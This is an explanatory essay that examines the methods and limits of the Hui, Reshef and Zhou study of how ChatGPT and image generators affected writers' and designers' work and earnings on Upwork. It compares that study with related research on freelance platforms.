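# What the Hui, Reshef and Zhou study of AI and freelance work can and cannot show

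## The study, its estimates and what the percentages mean

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or other content from a written instruction. It reached the general public in 2022 with the release of two image generators, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 in April and Midjourney in July, and OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November. Economic theory doesn't clearly predict how such tools affect paid work, because they can make a worker faster and so more worth hiring, or they can do the work in the worker's place. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) was among the first studies to examine the effect on people's actual jobs and earnings.

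Xiang Hui and Oren Reshef are at Washington University in St. Louis, where Hui works on marketing and Reshef on strategy and entrepreneurship, and Luofeng Zhou is at New York University, according to WashU Olin Business School's *Study of generative AI’s impact wins Olin Award* (2025). They circulated the study as a working paper in August 2023, and *Organization Science* published it in 2024.

Hui, Reshef and Zhou use data from Upwork, one of the world's largest online labour markets. An employer posts a task, freelancers send proposals, and the employer hires one or more of them. The tasks are mostly remote and short, and range from data entry to software development. The researchers chose this setting because it adjusts quickly. As they argue in Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, their plain-language account of the study, a salaried job comes with a rigid contract and a bundle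 of duties (emails, meetings, clients), so a firm that hands some of its writing to ChatGPT may well keep its copywriter, and the change won't show up in employment statistics for a while. On Upwork, employers make a new hiring decision for each task, and the platform shows each freelancer's past jobs and pay.

### Difference-in-differences

Hui, Reshef and Zhou used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the before-and-after change in an affected group with the change over the same period in a less affected group. Freelance work rises and falls for many reasons, so comparing only writers' work before and after ChatGPT's release would do little to isolate its effect.

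Suppose the writers on a platform start 40 jobs in October and 30 in January, while the data-entry clerks start 80 and then 72. The writers' total falls by 10, but the clerks' total falls by 8 even though no new tool affected their work. If the writers' total would have fallen by 8 anyway, the tool accounts for only 2 of the lost jobs. This estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups' totals would have changed by the same amount without the tool.

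The estimated loss depends on whether "alike" means that the trends run parallel in percentages or in numbers of jobs. The clerks lost 10% of their jobs, or 8 jobs. If the writers had also lost 10%, they would have had 36 jobs in January, and their actual 30 is 17% below that. If they had instead lost 8 jobs, they would have had 32, and 30 is 6% below that.

In the ChatGPT analysis the treated occupations, those the authors class as most affected, are writing, proofreading and copyediting. The comparison occupations are the other Upwork occupations, minus design, image editing and art, which the authors analyse separately. With many freelancers and many months, the subtraction becomes a regression:

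Yᵢₜ = β (Postₜ × Tᵢ) + γXᵢₜ + αᵢ + δₜ + εᵢₜ

- Yᵢₜ is the outcome for freelancer i in month t, for example the number of jobs started.
- αᵢ is the freelancer fixed effect, a separate constant for each person. It takes out whatever stays the same about that person over the period, such as country, occupation or lasting skill.
- δₜ is the month fixed effect, which takes out whatever hits all freelancers in a given month, such as Christmas or a weak economy.
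- Xᵢₜ stands for the control variables, with weights γ: the freelancer's average feedback score, a marker for a missing score, past monthly income and the number of previous jobs.
- Postₜ × Tᵢ is the interaction. It equals 1 for freelancers in treated occupations in the months after ChatGPT's release, and 0 for everybody else and for all earlier months.
- εᵢₜ is what remains unexplained.

The study's estimate is β, the extra change among writers after the release. The model has no separate term for being a writer because the freelancer fixed effects already absorb it, and no separate term for the period after November 2022 because the month fixed effects absorb that. Hui, Reshef and Zhou cluster their standard errors (the measure of statistical noise around each estimate) by occupation. ChatGPT became available to copyeditors as a group, and a bad month for copyediting should not count as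 thousands of independent pieces of evidence.

### The ChatGPT estimates

The sample covers 79,322 freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023, or about 1.24 million freelancer-months. The average freelancer started a job in only 18% of months, with 0.35 jobs and about $181 of income per month. Hui and colleagues estimate the total effect on jobs and income, then split it into an extensive margin, which is whether a freelancer gets any job in a month, and an intensive margin, which is how much work the freelancer gets in months with at least one job.

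| Outcome | Estimate (β) | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jobs per month, transformed | −0.020 | 0.004 |
| Income per month, transformed | −0.052 | 0.016 |
| Any job in the month (1 or 0) | −0.012 | 0.002 |
| Jobs in months with at least one job, transformed | −0.047 | 0.011 |
| Income in months with at least one job, transformed | −0.051 | 0.033 |

All but the last of the five estimates are clearly different from zero. The last estimate's standard error is slightly larger in the paper's text, at 0.037. The first two estimates are almost the same for the image generators, at −0.021 and −0.052.

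The third row is the easiest to read because it involves no transformation. The chance that a writer gets any job in a month fell by 1.2 percentage points relative to other freelancers. The paper's introduction mistakenly gives this as "1.2% less likely". Measured against the average chance of 18% across the whole sample, a drop of 1.2 points is a fall of about 7%. The results section gives roughly 10%, which would fit a starting chance of 12%, and writers may well have started below the sample average.

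The headline figures come from the first two rows, which the authors read as 2% fewer jobs and 5.2% lower earnings, although neither number is a percentage in the ordinary sense. Others repeated the figures as percentages. TheWrap's *Study Finds ChatGPT Drives Down Freelance Work, Pay* reported a "5.2% plunge in monthly earnings" among 92,547 freelance writers, but 92,547 is the sample size in the working paper's text and covers the comparison occupations as well as writers.

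### Why −0.052 is not a fall of 5.2%

Economists often study income in logarithms because a small difference in logs is close to a percentage change. A change of −0.05 in the log of income, for example, means about 5% less income. But zero has no logarithm, and freelancers had no job in 82% of the freelancer-months here. The study therefore uses the inverse hyperbolic sine, log(y + √(y² + 1)), which equals zero when y is zero and is very close to log(2y) when y is large. In the working-paper version of *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2023) call the outcomes "logged" and name the transformation in the table notes.

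The substitute works well as long as everyone has some income before and after, but not when people move to or from zero. An increase from nothing to $1,000 can't be expressed as a percentage, so the transformation has to assign it a value that depends on the unit of measurement.

Suppose 18 of 100 freelancers earn $1,000 each and the rest earn nothing. If one of the 18 drops to zero, total income falls from $18,000 to $17,000, or 5.6%. The inverse hyperbolic sine of 1,000 is about 7.6, so the average transformed value over the 100 people falls by 0.076. If the same income is measured in cents, the inverse hyperbolic sine of 100,000 is about 12.2, so the average falls by 0.122. Reading these changes as percentages gives a loss of 7.6% or 12.2%, depending on the unit, but the actual loss is 5.6%. If all 18 had instead kept working and each had earned 5.6% less, the average transformed value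 would have fallen by only 0.010 in either unit.

Chen and Roth (2022), in *Logs with zeros?*, proved that this defect is general. If a treatment changes the share of zeros, then for any transformation that accepts zeros but behaves like a logarithm at large values, changing the outcome's unit can produce an estimated effect of any size. Multiplying the outcome by a large factor a shifts the estimate by about log(a) times the treatment's effect on the extensive margin, meaning the share of outcomes that are not zero. When they re-ran analyses from ten *American Economic Review* papers with the outcome multiplied by 100, the estimate more than doubled in five of them.

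By this rule, measuring Upwork income in cents instead of dollars should lower the estimate by about 0.055, because the log of 100 is about 4.6 and the effect on the extensive margin is −0.012. The headline estimate would then have been a loss of nearly 11% for the same freelancers over the same months.

A robustness check in the study's appendix supports the rule. Hui, Reshef and Zhou replaced the inverse hyperbolic sine with log(1 + x), and the income estimate went from −0.052 to −0.043 (standard error 0.015). For large amounts, log(1 + x) is smaller by log(2), as if income had been counted in units of two dollars instead of one. The rule predicts a gap of 0.7 × 0.012, or about 0.008, between the two estimates, and the actual gap is 0.009. The authors take the similar result as reassurance. It shows that the direction of the effect survives, but log(1 + x) has the same defect as the inverse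 hyperbolic sine, so the check cannot confirm that 5.2% is the right size.

### How many jobs did writers lose?

The choice of unit is less arbitrary for jobs, because people count whole jobs. But the numbers are tiny, and the inverse hyperbolic sine resembles a logarithm only for large numbers. Going from one job to none lowers the transformed value by 0.88, and going from two to one lowers it by 0.56. Because each lost job lowers the value by less than 1, an average fall of 0.020 implies at least 0.020 fewer jobs per freelancer-month, provided that no writer gained work. That minimum is close to 6% of the sample average of 0.35 jobs, not 2%.

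Chen and Roth recommend Poisson regression for anyone who wants a real percentage, because it estimates the proportional change in the average outcome, zeros included, and does not depend on the unit. Hui and colleagues report one for jobs in the same appendix, with a coefficient of −0.154 (standard error 0.060). Since e to the power −0.154 is 0.857, the average number of jobs was about 14% lower than it would otherwise have been, with a wide 95% interval of about 4% to 24% lower. A negative binomial model, which allows for more scattered counts than the Poisson, gives nearly the same coefficient (−0.149, standard error 0.016).

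The logit model in that table covers only whether a freelancer worked in a given month. Its estimate of −0.196 (standard error 0.039) means the odds of working fell by about 18%. This is hard to compare with the 1.2 points in the main results, because a logit with freelancer fixed effects can use only people who had both working and idle months. That is presumably why the number of observations drops from 1.24 million to about 790,000.

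The other results in the main table support the Poisson estimate. If about 7% fewer months brought any work, and the remaining working months brought nearly 5% fewer jobs, the total loss is around 11%. The 5% figure needs some care, because the freelancers who still find work after ChatGPT may differ from those who found work before. Chen and Roth show that, in general, the effect on whether freelancers find work can't be cleanly separated from the effect on how many jobs they get without further assumptions. Even with this uncertainty, 11% is much closer to 14% than to 2%.

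These results do not establish 14% as the new headline figure. The Poisson model assumes parallel trends in percentage terms, while the main regression assumes them in transformed jobs, and in the example of the writers and the clerks, switching between such assumptions raised the estimated loss from 6% to 17%. Busy freelancers also count for more in a Poisson estimate, because they hold more of the jobs. In addition, the notes under the main results list both freelancer and month fixed effects, but the notes under the appendix table leave out the month effects. If the model left them out too, the estimate could include the effect of a general change on Upwork after November 2022. If the design is sound, the proportional loss of jobs was probably well above 2%, but the results do not support a more precise figure.

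The effect on income is less clear because the study reports no Poisson estimate for it, and here the error could run in either direction. Suppose ChatGPT's only effect was to remove all work from 1.2% of all writers' months, and that each of those months would otherwise have brought in a single $50 job. The transformed income estimate would be about −0.055, almost exactly what the study found, but the writers would have lost only about a third of one percent of their income, based on the sample average of $181 a month. If each lost month had been worth $1,000, the average for a working month in the sample, the loss would have been nearly 7%.

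## Whether the comparison between occupations isolates the effect of AI

Whatever scale is right for the losses, they count as losses from ChatGPT only if the comparison occupations show how writers would have fared without it. Writing may have been losing ground to other freelance work anyway, and ChatGPT may have changed the other work too. What the regression measures is therefore a sum:

estimate = effect on treated occupations − effect on comparison occupations + difference in trends without ChatGPT

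The last term is how much writers would have gained or lost relative to other freelancers if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. The estimate equals the effect on writers if the last two terms are zero or cancel each other out.

### Which occupations are treated

Hui and colleagues give several reasons for singling out writing, proofreading and copyediting. ChatGPT is designed to produce text, and a client can paste a draft into it and judge the result immediately. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had human experts and GPT-4 rate how far language models could take over or speed up each occupation's tasks. Writing consistently ranks among the five most exposed occupations. Hui and colleagues also compared US Google searches that pair "GPT" with the name of a field of work on Upwork, and "GPT writing" was by far the most common.

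This is good evidence that ChatGPT affected writing more than other work, but much weaker evidence that it did not affect other work. In their Brookings article, the authors cite Eloundou and colleagues' estimate that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of US workers. They also name administrative services, video editing and data entry as work where they expected little or no direct impact. But the comparison group is much wider and includes software development and customer service, and apparently translation, which the paper lists among ChatGPT's immediate uses.

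Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, divided the occupations differently. They collected about 1.39 million job posts from July 2021 to July 2023 on a large, unnamed platform and used an algorithm to group them by the skills employers asked for. Their treated group for ChatGPT consists of writing, engineering, and software, app and web development. Their comparison group consists of data entry, audio services and video services, which they call manual-intensive. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts in the treated group had fallen 21% more than posts in the comparison group, and the journal version (2025) gives the same figure. The relative fall was about 30% for writing, 21% for software, app and web development, and 10% for engineering.

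The Upwork study includes programmers in its comparison group, but Demirci and colleagues found that ChatGPT harmed them. Even data entry, a comparison occupation in both studies, looks doubtful. In the raw figures of Demirci and colleagues, the average log number of posts fell by 0.24 in data entry, as much as in engineering, but by only 0.07 in audio and in video services. Something other than AI may have caused the fall in data entry, but it is hard to treat the occupation as showing what happens to work that AI doesn't affect.

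Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, defined the treated group even more broadly. They grouped jobs with similar skill requirements on a leading freelance platform into 1,082 submarkets, and assigned 85% of these to the treated group based on their exposure to language models. Job posts in the treated submarkets fell by about 20% relative to the rest. By this standard, most of the comparison occupations in the Upwork study would probably count as treated.

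### Parallel trends and the months before the release

Let Y(0) be a freelancer's jobs or income in a given month, after the inverse hyperbolic sine transformation, if ChatGPT had not existed. Leaving the control variables aside, parallel trends means that

average change in Y(0) among treated freelancers = average change in Y(0) among comparison freelancers

where the change runs from January–November 2022 to December 2022–April 2023. Writers may earn less than programmers throughout, because only the changes have to match. Nobody can observe Y(0) for writers after the release, so nobody can test the assumption directly.

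To check whether the two groups moved together before the release, Hui and colleagues replaced the single before-and-after term in their regression with a separate estimate for each month, measured against October 2022. They report that the trends were similar until the release, when writers' jobs and income dropped sharply, and that the drop persisted and grew.

The check would detect a large divergence but could easily miss a slow one. Suppose writers' transformed income had been falling by 0.0065 a month relative to other freelancers since January 2022, for reasons unrelated to AI. The midpoints of the before and after periods are eight months apart, so this decline alone would produce an estimate of −0.052, the study's whole income effect. In the monthly chart, January 2022 would be about 0.06 above October, and the months in between would be closer to October's level. If each monthly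 estimate had a standard error of 0.03, none of these gaps would be expected to be statistically significant. Finding no significant difference before the release is therefore weak evidence that no difference existed.

A slow decline would not produce a sharp drop when ChatGPT was released, so it is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. But it could explain part of the later growth in the losses just as well as the gradual spread of ChatGPT could.

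Freelance occupations don't reliably follow the same trends. Demirci and colleagues excluded social media marketing, search engine optimisation and statistical analysis from their main sample because these were already following different trends before ChatGPT's release, although they report that including them makes little difference. Hui and colleagues don't report screening their comparison group in this way.

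### Seasons and the economy

Month fixed effects don't control for seasonal or economic changes that affect occupations differently. December may be worse for copywriters than for accountants, for example, or clients may cancel blog posts before software maintenance in a slowdown. All five months after ChatGPT's release fall between December and April, so seasonality is an obvious alternative explanation.

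The monthly chart helps somewhat, because the data include one earlier January to April. If those months were regularly bad for writers, the estimates for early 2022 should have been clearly negative, and Hui, Reshef and Zhou report no such result. But one year isn't enough to distinguish a seasonal effect from a trend, since a seasonal dip in early 2022 could hide a downward trend that began from a higher level. The data also include no earlier December.

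Hui and colleagues ran further checks, and their results for ChatGPT and the image generators appear below with standard errors in brackets.

| Version of the analysis | ChatGPT: jobs | ChatGPT: income | Image generators: jobs | Image generators: income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main estimate | −0.020 (0.004) | −0.052 (0.016) | −0.021 (0.005) | −0.052 (0.019) |
| Same freelancers a year earlier | −0.015 (0.004) | −0.095 (0.018) | −0.043 (0.005) | −0.170 (0.020) |
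| Matched freelancers | −0.022 (0.004) | −0.074 (0.015) | −0.019 (0.004) | −0.048 (0.015) |
| No control variables | −0.015 (0.006) | −0.035 (0.023) | −0.032 (0.006) | −0.022 (0.024) |

To account for seasonality, Hui, Reshef and Zhou compared writers with themselves in the same calendar months a year earlier. The income loss rises to 0.095. This comparison removes any seasonal pattern that repeats every year, but it also drops the comparison occupations. If business across Upwork was worse in the winter of 2022–23 than the year before, the whole decline would count as an effect of ChatGPT.

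The details suggest that something like this happened. In the year-earlier check, the chance that a writer got any job in a month fell by only 0.3 percentage points (standard error 0.3, not significant), against 1.2 in the main analysis. Income in months with at least one job fell by 0.317 log points, or about 27%, against about 5% in the main analysis. If writers lost that much, but only about 5% relative to other freelancers, then other freelancers' income in months with work would also have fallen sharply. The check agrees with the main result that writers lost income, but differs on how much of the loss came from getting no work in some months and how much from earning less in months with work.

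Liu and colleagues tested for seasonal effects while keeping their comparison group. They repeated their analysis on data from September 2021 to August 2022, as if ChatGPT had been released on 30 November 2021. The estimate for job posts was −0.020 (standard error 0.032) with the false release date, against −0.221 with the real one. A recurring winter slump in text and programming work therefore can't explain most of their result. This is probably the best evidence against the seasonal explanation, although it comes from a different study and covers much more than writing.

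The comparison between occupations doesn't rule out a shock peculiar to the winter of 2022–23, and Liu and colleagues concede that they can't fully isolate outside influences. Such a shock could also bias the estimate towards zero. Demirci and colleagues excluded blockchain and cryptocurrency work because that industry had slumped. A similar slump among the comparison occupations would make writers' losses look smaller than they were.

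### Matching and control variables

Writers may also differ from other freelancers in characteristics such as experience or hourly rate. Hui and colleagues addressed this with coarsened exact matching, which groups freelancers into broad bins by past employment, past income, education, Upwork badges, success rate and hourly rate, then compares writers with other freelancers in the same bins. With this matching, the estimated income loss from ChatGPT rises to 0.074, while the estimates for the image generators shrink slightly.

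The authors describe these as characteristics from before the release, but they could see badges, success rates and hourly rates only as of April 2023. A writer who lost clients to ChatGPT and cut her rate from $40 to $25 would be put in the same bin as people who had charged $25 all along. The matched sample for ChatGPT is also larger than the main sample, at 1.30 million freelancer-months against 1.24 million, which is odd because matching normally discards people without a match. Most importantly, matching makes the people more alike but leaves them in different occupations, so if demand for writing fell for some reason other than AI, the matched writers were affected too.

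The control variables matter more than Hui, Reshef and Zhou suggest. Without them, the income estimate for ChatGPT is −0.035 (standard error 0.023), which is not significantly different from zero. It is also a third smaller than the estimate with controls, although the paper describes the estimates without controls as largely unchanged but noisier. For the image generators, the income estimate shrinks by more than half, to −0.022 (standard error 0.024), and is not significant either. The effects on the number of jobs remain significant in both cases.

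It isn't obvious which version to prefer. The controls include each freelancer's past monthly income and number of previous jobs, and ChatGPT may have changed both from December 2022 onwards. If a writer lost two jobs that December because of ChatGPT, the January regression compares her with people who had similarly little recent work, and so attributes part of ChatGPT's effect to her record. Liu and colleagues left such controls out of their main analysis for this reason. When they added controls as a check, their estimate for the total value of transactions shrank from −0.315 to −0.267.

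In the Upwork study the controls increase the income loss instead. The arithmetic of regression links the two estimates exactly:

estimate without controls = estimate with controls + (weight of the controls × relative change in the controls)

The estimated effect of ChatGPT on income is −0.035 without the controls and −0.052 with them. The difference of 0.017 could reflect differences between writers and other freelancers that have nothing to do with AI, in which case the controls are right to remove it, or it could come from ChatGPT itself. The regression compares each person with their own average, so a busy spell tends to precede months that fall below that average, and the record of past jobs can get a negative weight. If ChatGPT then slows the growth of writers' records, the regression predicts more work for them than they would have had without ChatGPT, and so overstates their loss.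 The published results don't show which explanation is right, so the evidence for a loss of jobs is firmer than the evidence for a loss of income.

Two other checks address only the statistical uncertainty of the estimates. The main results remain significant under a resampling method designed for small numbers of clusters. Clustering by 59 industries instead of 195 occupations raises the standard error for income from 0.016 to 0.022, but the estimate is still significant at the 5% level. Neither check can separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of another shock that hit all writing occupations at the same time.

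### The image generators

Image generators provide a second test, with different workers and a different date. A winter slump in writing work can't explain losses among designers that began the previous spring. This comparison also isolates the effect of AI better, because image generators have little direct use in bookkeeping or data entry.

The agreement between the two tests is less impressive than it looks in the published version. *Study* (Koziatek, 2023), an August 2023 news report from the authors' business school, put the losses for image workers at 3.7% of jobs and 9.4% of income. The published paper gives 2.1% and 5.2%, a little over half as much, and doesn't explain the revision. The ChatGPT figures did not change. In their Brookings article, the authors stress that the two effects are identical in size, but in the first version the effect on image workers was nearly twice as large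 as the ChatGPT effect. Both versions show losses for image workers, which matters more than whether the two effects match in size.

The image result is also less robust. A Poisson regression for jobs gives a coefficient of −0.053 with a standard error of 0.314, which is compatible with anything from a fall of half to a rise of three quarters.

Other studies have found different effects on image work. Demirci and colleagues found that posts for image work fell 17% relative to posts for manual-intensive jobs, including falls of about 18% for graphic design and 16% for 3D modelling. Liu and colleagues found no significant effect on image-related submarkets after July 2022 (−0.002 for job posts, standard error 0.040) or after ChatGPT's release (−0.054, standard error 0.034). The two datasets look similar, with about 2,700 skill tags each and posts from nearly the same two years, so the choice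 of comparison jobs may explain part of the difference.

### Is the estimate a lower bound?

Hui and colleagues accept that ChatGPT may have affected some comparison occupations. They argue that if it affected them less than it affected writing, the true loss to writers is at least as large as the estimate. Whether this holds depends on whether ChatGPT helped or hurt the comparison occupations.

The authors say the comparison understates the loss to writers if ChatGPT affected the other occupations less than writing. That is true if the other occupations also lost jobs, but if they gained jobs, the comparison overstates the loss. Suppose ChatGPT cut writers' jobs by 6% and jobs in the other occupations by 2%. The comparison gives −6 − (−2) = −4, which understates the loss. If ChatGPT instead cut writers' jobs by 3% and raised jobs in the other occupations by 2%, the comparison gives −3 −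 2 = −5, which overstates the loss even though ChatGPT still affected the other occupations less than writing.

Some of the occupations that Hui and colleagues use for comparison may have gained work from ChatGPT. Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023), in *AI and Jobs*, studied 13 markets on a freelance platform, using freelancers in construction design as the comparison group because they expected ChatGPT to have little effect on that work. They matched freelancers on their earlier work records and compared May–October 2022 with January–October 2023. Jobs fell by 9% for translators and about 8% for freelancers in professional and business writing, but rose by 6% for web developers. Ten of the 13 markets gained jobs, including data mining, financial planning and project management, which are kinds of work that Hui and colleagues use for comparison.

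Qiao and colleagues explain this with a model in which AI helps freelancers by lowering the cost of doing a job, but also lets clients do without them. The first effect is larger until AI can do enough of the tasks in an occupation, after which each further improvement reduces the work available to freelancers. On this account, ChatGPT had already passed that point for translation and writing but not for web development.

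However, web developers' gains are also measured against construction design. Photographers' jobs rose by about 24% on the same measure, more than in any other market, and it is hard to see how a text chatbot could have caused that. A simpler explanation is that construction design did poorly that year, which would make every other market look better by comparison and would mean that web developers may not have gained at all.

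In the other two studies, by contrast, posts for programming fell. Demirci and colleagues found a relative fall of 21% for software and web work. Liu and colleagues found about the same fall for programming as for other exposed work, with no significant difference. If these results also hold on Upwork, ChatGPT harmed a large part of the comparison group, and the lower-bound claim is right about the direction of the spillover.

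Freelancers can also carry the effect from one occupation to another. Liu and colleagues found that among people who had bid only on exposed work, the share of programming skills in the jobs they bid for rose by 2.3 percentage points relative to people who had bid on none. The exposed group included many people who already programmed, so this figure doesn't specifically measure writers moving into programming. Any newcomers would take work from established programmers and so lower the comparison group's results, which again supports the lower-bound claim.

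But moves of this kind also affect who counts as a writer. Hui and colleagues classified people by their profiles in April 2023 and kept only those working in one field. They would have counted a copywriter who had switched to programming by then as a programmer, and excluded one who offered both. Liu and colleagues estimate that exposed freelancers who didn't shift towards programming lost about a fifth of their earnings, while those who did had no significant loss. If writers on Upwork behaved similarly, the treated group contains too many of the people who did worst, and Hui and colleagues' estimate overstates the loss to those who were writers when ChatGPT appeared.

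Hui and colleagues publish only the difference between writers and everyone else. Separate before-and-after averages for each group would help show whether the gap opened because writers lost work or because others gained it. Demirci and colleagues give raw figures for their platform, where the average log number of job posts fell in every group, including the comparison jobs. A boom in the comparison jobs is therefore an unlikely explanation for the gap on that platform, but the figures don't show how much of the general fall was due to ChatGPT.

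## What data from one platform leave out

Even with perfect comparison occupations, data from Upwork could not fully show what happened to writers. The study covers only freelancers whose profiles were public in April 2023, months after ChatGPT's release, and only the work they did through Upwork.

### Building the sample

The researchers assembled their data in several steps:

1. They searched Upwork's 215 narrowest occupations and found 568,647 freelancers. Profiles that freelancers had set to private don't appear in such a search, and the researchers have no estimate of how many there are.
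2. They downloaded each profile as it stood that month, including badges, ratings and a history of past jobs with the pay for each.
3. They kept freelancers who worked in a single field, about 85% of the total.
4. To remove fake jobs that freelancers had set up to pad their records, they dropped anyone whose first job paid less than 5% or more than 500% of the average for that person's first five jobs.
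5. They kept freelancers with at least one completed job, which left about 80,000.

If the average in step 4 includes the first job, that job can't pay more than five times the average, so the upper limit would never apply. Yet the paper puts the two limits at roughly the 10th and 90th percentiles.

The paper doesn't give a count after each step, but steps 3 and 4 together would remove only about a third of the profiles. Most of the others probably belonged to people who had never completed a job, which is normal for such platforms. In *How Many Online Workers are there in the World?*, Kässi, Lehdonvirta and Stephany (2021) found that on the few platforms with data, an average of only 5% of registered users had ever worked. But step 5 also removes anyone who would have got a first job in early 2023 if ChatGPT had not existed.

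The treated group is fairly small. The check that compares writers with themselves a year earlier covers 11,746 people, about 15% of the 79,322 freelancers in the ChatGPT analysis.

### Freelancers who had already left

The sample consists of the profiles visible on one date, with their past work histories. A writer who closed her account in February 2023 is missing from it, as are her 2022 earnings.

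If ChatGPT drove some writers off the platform, the study understates the damage. Suppose 100 writers have equal amounts of work, and 10 of them lose all of it and close their accounts while the other 90 carry on as before. The group has lost 10% of its work, but data on the remaining 90 show no loss.

Omitting freelancers in the comparison occupations who left Upwork has the opposite effect. If 10 of 100 programmers find salaried jobs and close their accounts, programming work on Upwork would appear steady in the data on the remaining 90. Writers who lost 10% of their work but kept their profiles would then seem to have fared worse than programmers, although work on the platform fell equally in both groups.

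The direction of the bias therefore depends on which group had more people close or hide their profiles. ChatGPT is a reason to expect more closures among writers, which would make the estimated loss too small, but Hui and colleagues have no data on closures. The bias may be modest, because freelancers who stop working but keep their profiles searchable stay in the data, recorded as having no jobs. Suppose an extra 2% of writers closed their accounts when ChatGPT appeared, and would otherwise have found work in 18% of months, like the average freelancer. The fall in a writer's chance of getting any job would then be about 1.5 percentage points instead of 1.2. If an extra 2% of freelancers in the comparison occupations had closed their accounts instead, the fall would be about 0.8 points.

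The data also leave out any pay received after they were collected. The study assigns a job's pay to the month the job started, so a job that ran from March to August 2023 would show at most two months' pay. The month fixed effects correct for this only if writing jobs last about as long as other jobs. If programming jobs tend to last longer, the data miss more of the comparison occupations' recent income, and the writers' loss looks too small.

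### Did top freelancers lose most?

Hui and colleagues also examined whether ChatGPT hurt better freelancers less. They estimated how the effect on writers varied with each of six measures of quality, tested separately. A negative number in the table means that writers who ranked higher on that measure lost more. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Measure | Date of measure | Extra effect on jobs | Extra effect on income |
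| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of past jobs | November 2022 | −0.002 (0.003) | −0.015 (0.013) |
| Past income | November 2022 | −0.005 (0.002) | −0.017 (0.009) |
| Experience level that past clients asked for | November 2022 | −0.012 (0.006) | −0.027 (0.017) |
| Top Rated badge | April 2023 | −0.024 (0.007) | −0.087 (0.033) |
| Hourly rate | April 2023 | −0.010 (0.003) | −0.043 (0.018) |
| Success rate | April 2023 | −0.028 (0.007) | −0.107 (0.030) |

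The measures have different scales, so the sizes aren't comparable between rows. But of the six measures, only the three that date from after ChatGPT's release show a significantly larger income loss for higher-ranked writers at the 5% level.

As in the matching check, ChatGPT may have changed the later measures. A freelancer needs at least $1,000 of earnings in the past 12 months and some activity in the past 90 days to hold the Top Rated badge, according to Upwork's help page. A reply to Saddam H (2021) on the company's forum lists the same thresholds, so they were in force before the study period. The success score is based on the past 6, 12 and 24 months, according to Upwork's *How Job Success Score is Calculated*. A top-rated writer who lost her clients that winter could therefore have lost her badge by April and been counted in the regression as a writer without one. This error would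 hide the pattern that Hui and colleagues found rather than create it.

The pattern could also arise because freelancers who rarely work have less work to lose. In the sample, 34% of freelancers hold the badge. Suppose badge holders find work in 30% of months and the others in 12%, which fits the overall average of 18%. If ChatGPT reduced both groups' working months by a tenth, the chance of working in a given month would fall by 3 percentage points for badge holders and 1.2 points for the others. The regression would show a larger loss for top freelancers even though both groups lost the same proportion of their work.

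The success rate is especially prone to this problem. At the time, freelancers got a score only after at least four projects within 24 months, according to Upwork's *Job Success Score Update* (2023). The average success rate in the sample is 62%, with a standard deviation of 46 points. This suggests that about a third of the freelancers had no score and that the study counted them as zero. For writers at zero, the estimated income effect is 0.001, or almost nothing. The largest number in the table may therefore mostly reflect a difference between writers with regular work and writers with almost none.

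Past income has the same weakness, and the paper also misstates its effect. According to the text, 1% more past earnings led to a further fall of 0.5% in jobs and 1.7% in income. The regression transforms both past earnings and the outcomes, so the correct figures are about a hundredth of these. A writer with ten times the past income of another lost only about 0.04 more in transformed income.

The experience level that clients asked for, from entry to expert, probably depends less on how much work a freelancer has. By this measure, the strongest evidence that top freelancers lost most comes from the image generators. Image workers whose past jobs called for more experience lost significantly more jobs (−0.031, standard error 0.009) and income (−0.088, standard error 0.040). For writers, the difference is significant only for jobs.

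Hui and colleagues offer several possible explanations, including that AI helps weaker freelancers more, or that top freelancers kept their prices high when a cheap substitute appeared. They can't test these because they don't know which freelancers used AI. In the paper they call the evidence suggestive, but in their Brookings article they state as fact that top freelancers suffered more, and describe the losses as especially pronounced among experienced ones. The number of past jobs is the most direct measure of experience on Upwork, and it makes no significant difference for writers or image workers.

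### What a lost Upwork job can mean

A writer may start fewer jobs on Upwork because her clients are using ChatGPT, because they hired someone through another marketplace or directly, or because she took a salaried job and stopped bidding. Her Upwork history looks the same in each case. Hui and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether clients wanted less freelance writing or freelancers offered less of it.

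Prices could help distinguish a drop in demand from a drop in supply, because pay tends to fall in the first case and rise in the second. However, the study measures price only roughly, as monthly income divided by the number of jobs, which also changes when jobs get longer or shorter. Job posts are better evidence about demand. Demirci and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both found that clients posted fewer jobs in exposed fields, so freelancers' own choices probably don't explain the whole decline. But a drop in posts doesn't show whether clients turned to ChatGPT or to other suppliers.

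In a footnote, Hui and colleagues concede that they can't observe paid work outside Upwork, and so can't say whether writers' total employment fell. They argue that few people use several platforms and that online and offline hiring are poor substitutes for each other. For both points they cite Horton's *Price Floors and Employer Preferences* (2017), a study of minimum wages on a large online labour market.

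Horton randomly assigned about 160,000 job openings either to no minimum wage or to a minimum of $2, $3 or $4 an hour. The $4 minimum lowered the share of openings that led to a hire by 2 percentage points, from 35%. Employers could have hired elsewhere instead, so Horton needed to know how easily they switch. The platform's own surveys suggested that employers rarely post the same job on several platforms and that offline hiring is a very weak substitute, but the paper gives no figures from these surveys. The surveys also don't show how many platforms a writer uses, which affects her total income.

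To test for switching, Horton checked whether the titles of jobs in the $4 group also appeared on one rival platform. About 15.5% of titles in the comparison group did, and the share was 0.34 percentage points higher in the $4 group (standard error 0.69). Horton interprets this as no displacement, but the 95% interval extends to about 1.7 points, which is not small compared with a 2-point fall in hiring. Horton reports no direct evidence from the experiment on offline hiring. The platform later imposed a minimum wage on everyone, and the published version of the study, Horton (2025), reports a large fall in postings of the jobs the minimum wage affected.

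Freelancers, unlike employers, often use several platforms. In the surveys that Kässi and colleagues combined, only 48% of online freelancers worked on a single platform, and the average freelancer used 1.83. The samples were small and came from a limited set of countries, and the surveys included kinds of online work other than Upwork's. Still, they don't support the claim that the freelancers whose income Hui and colleagues study rarely use several platforms.

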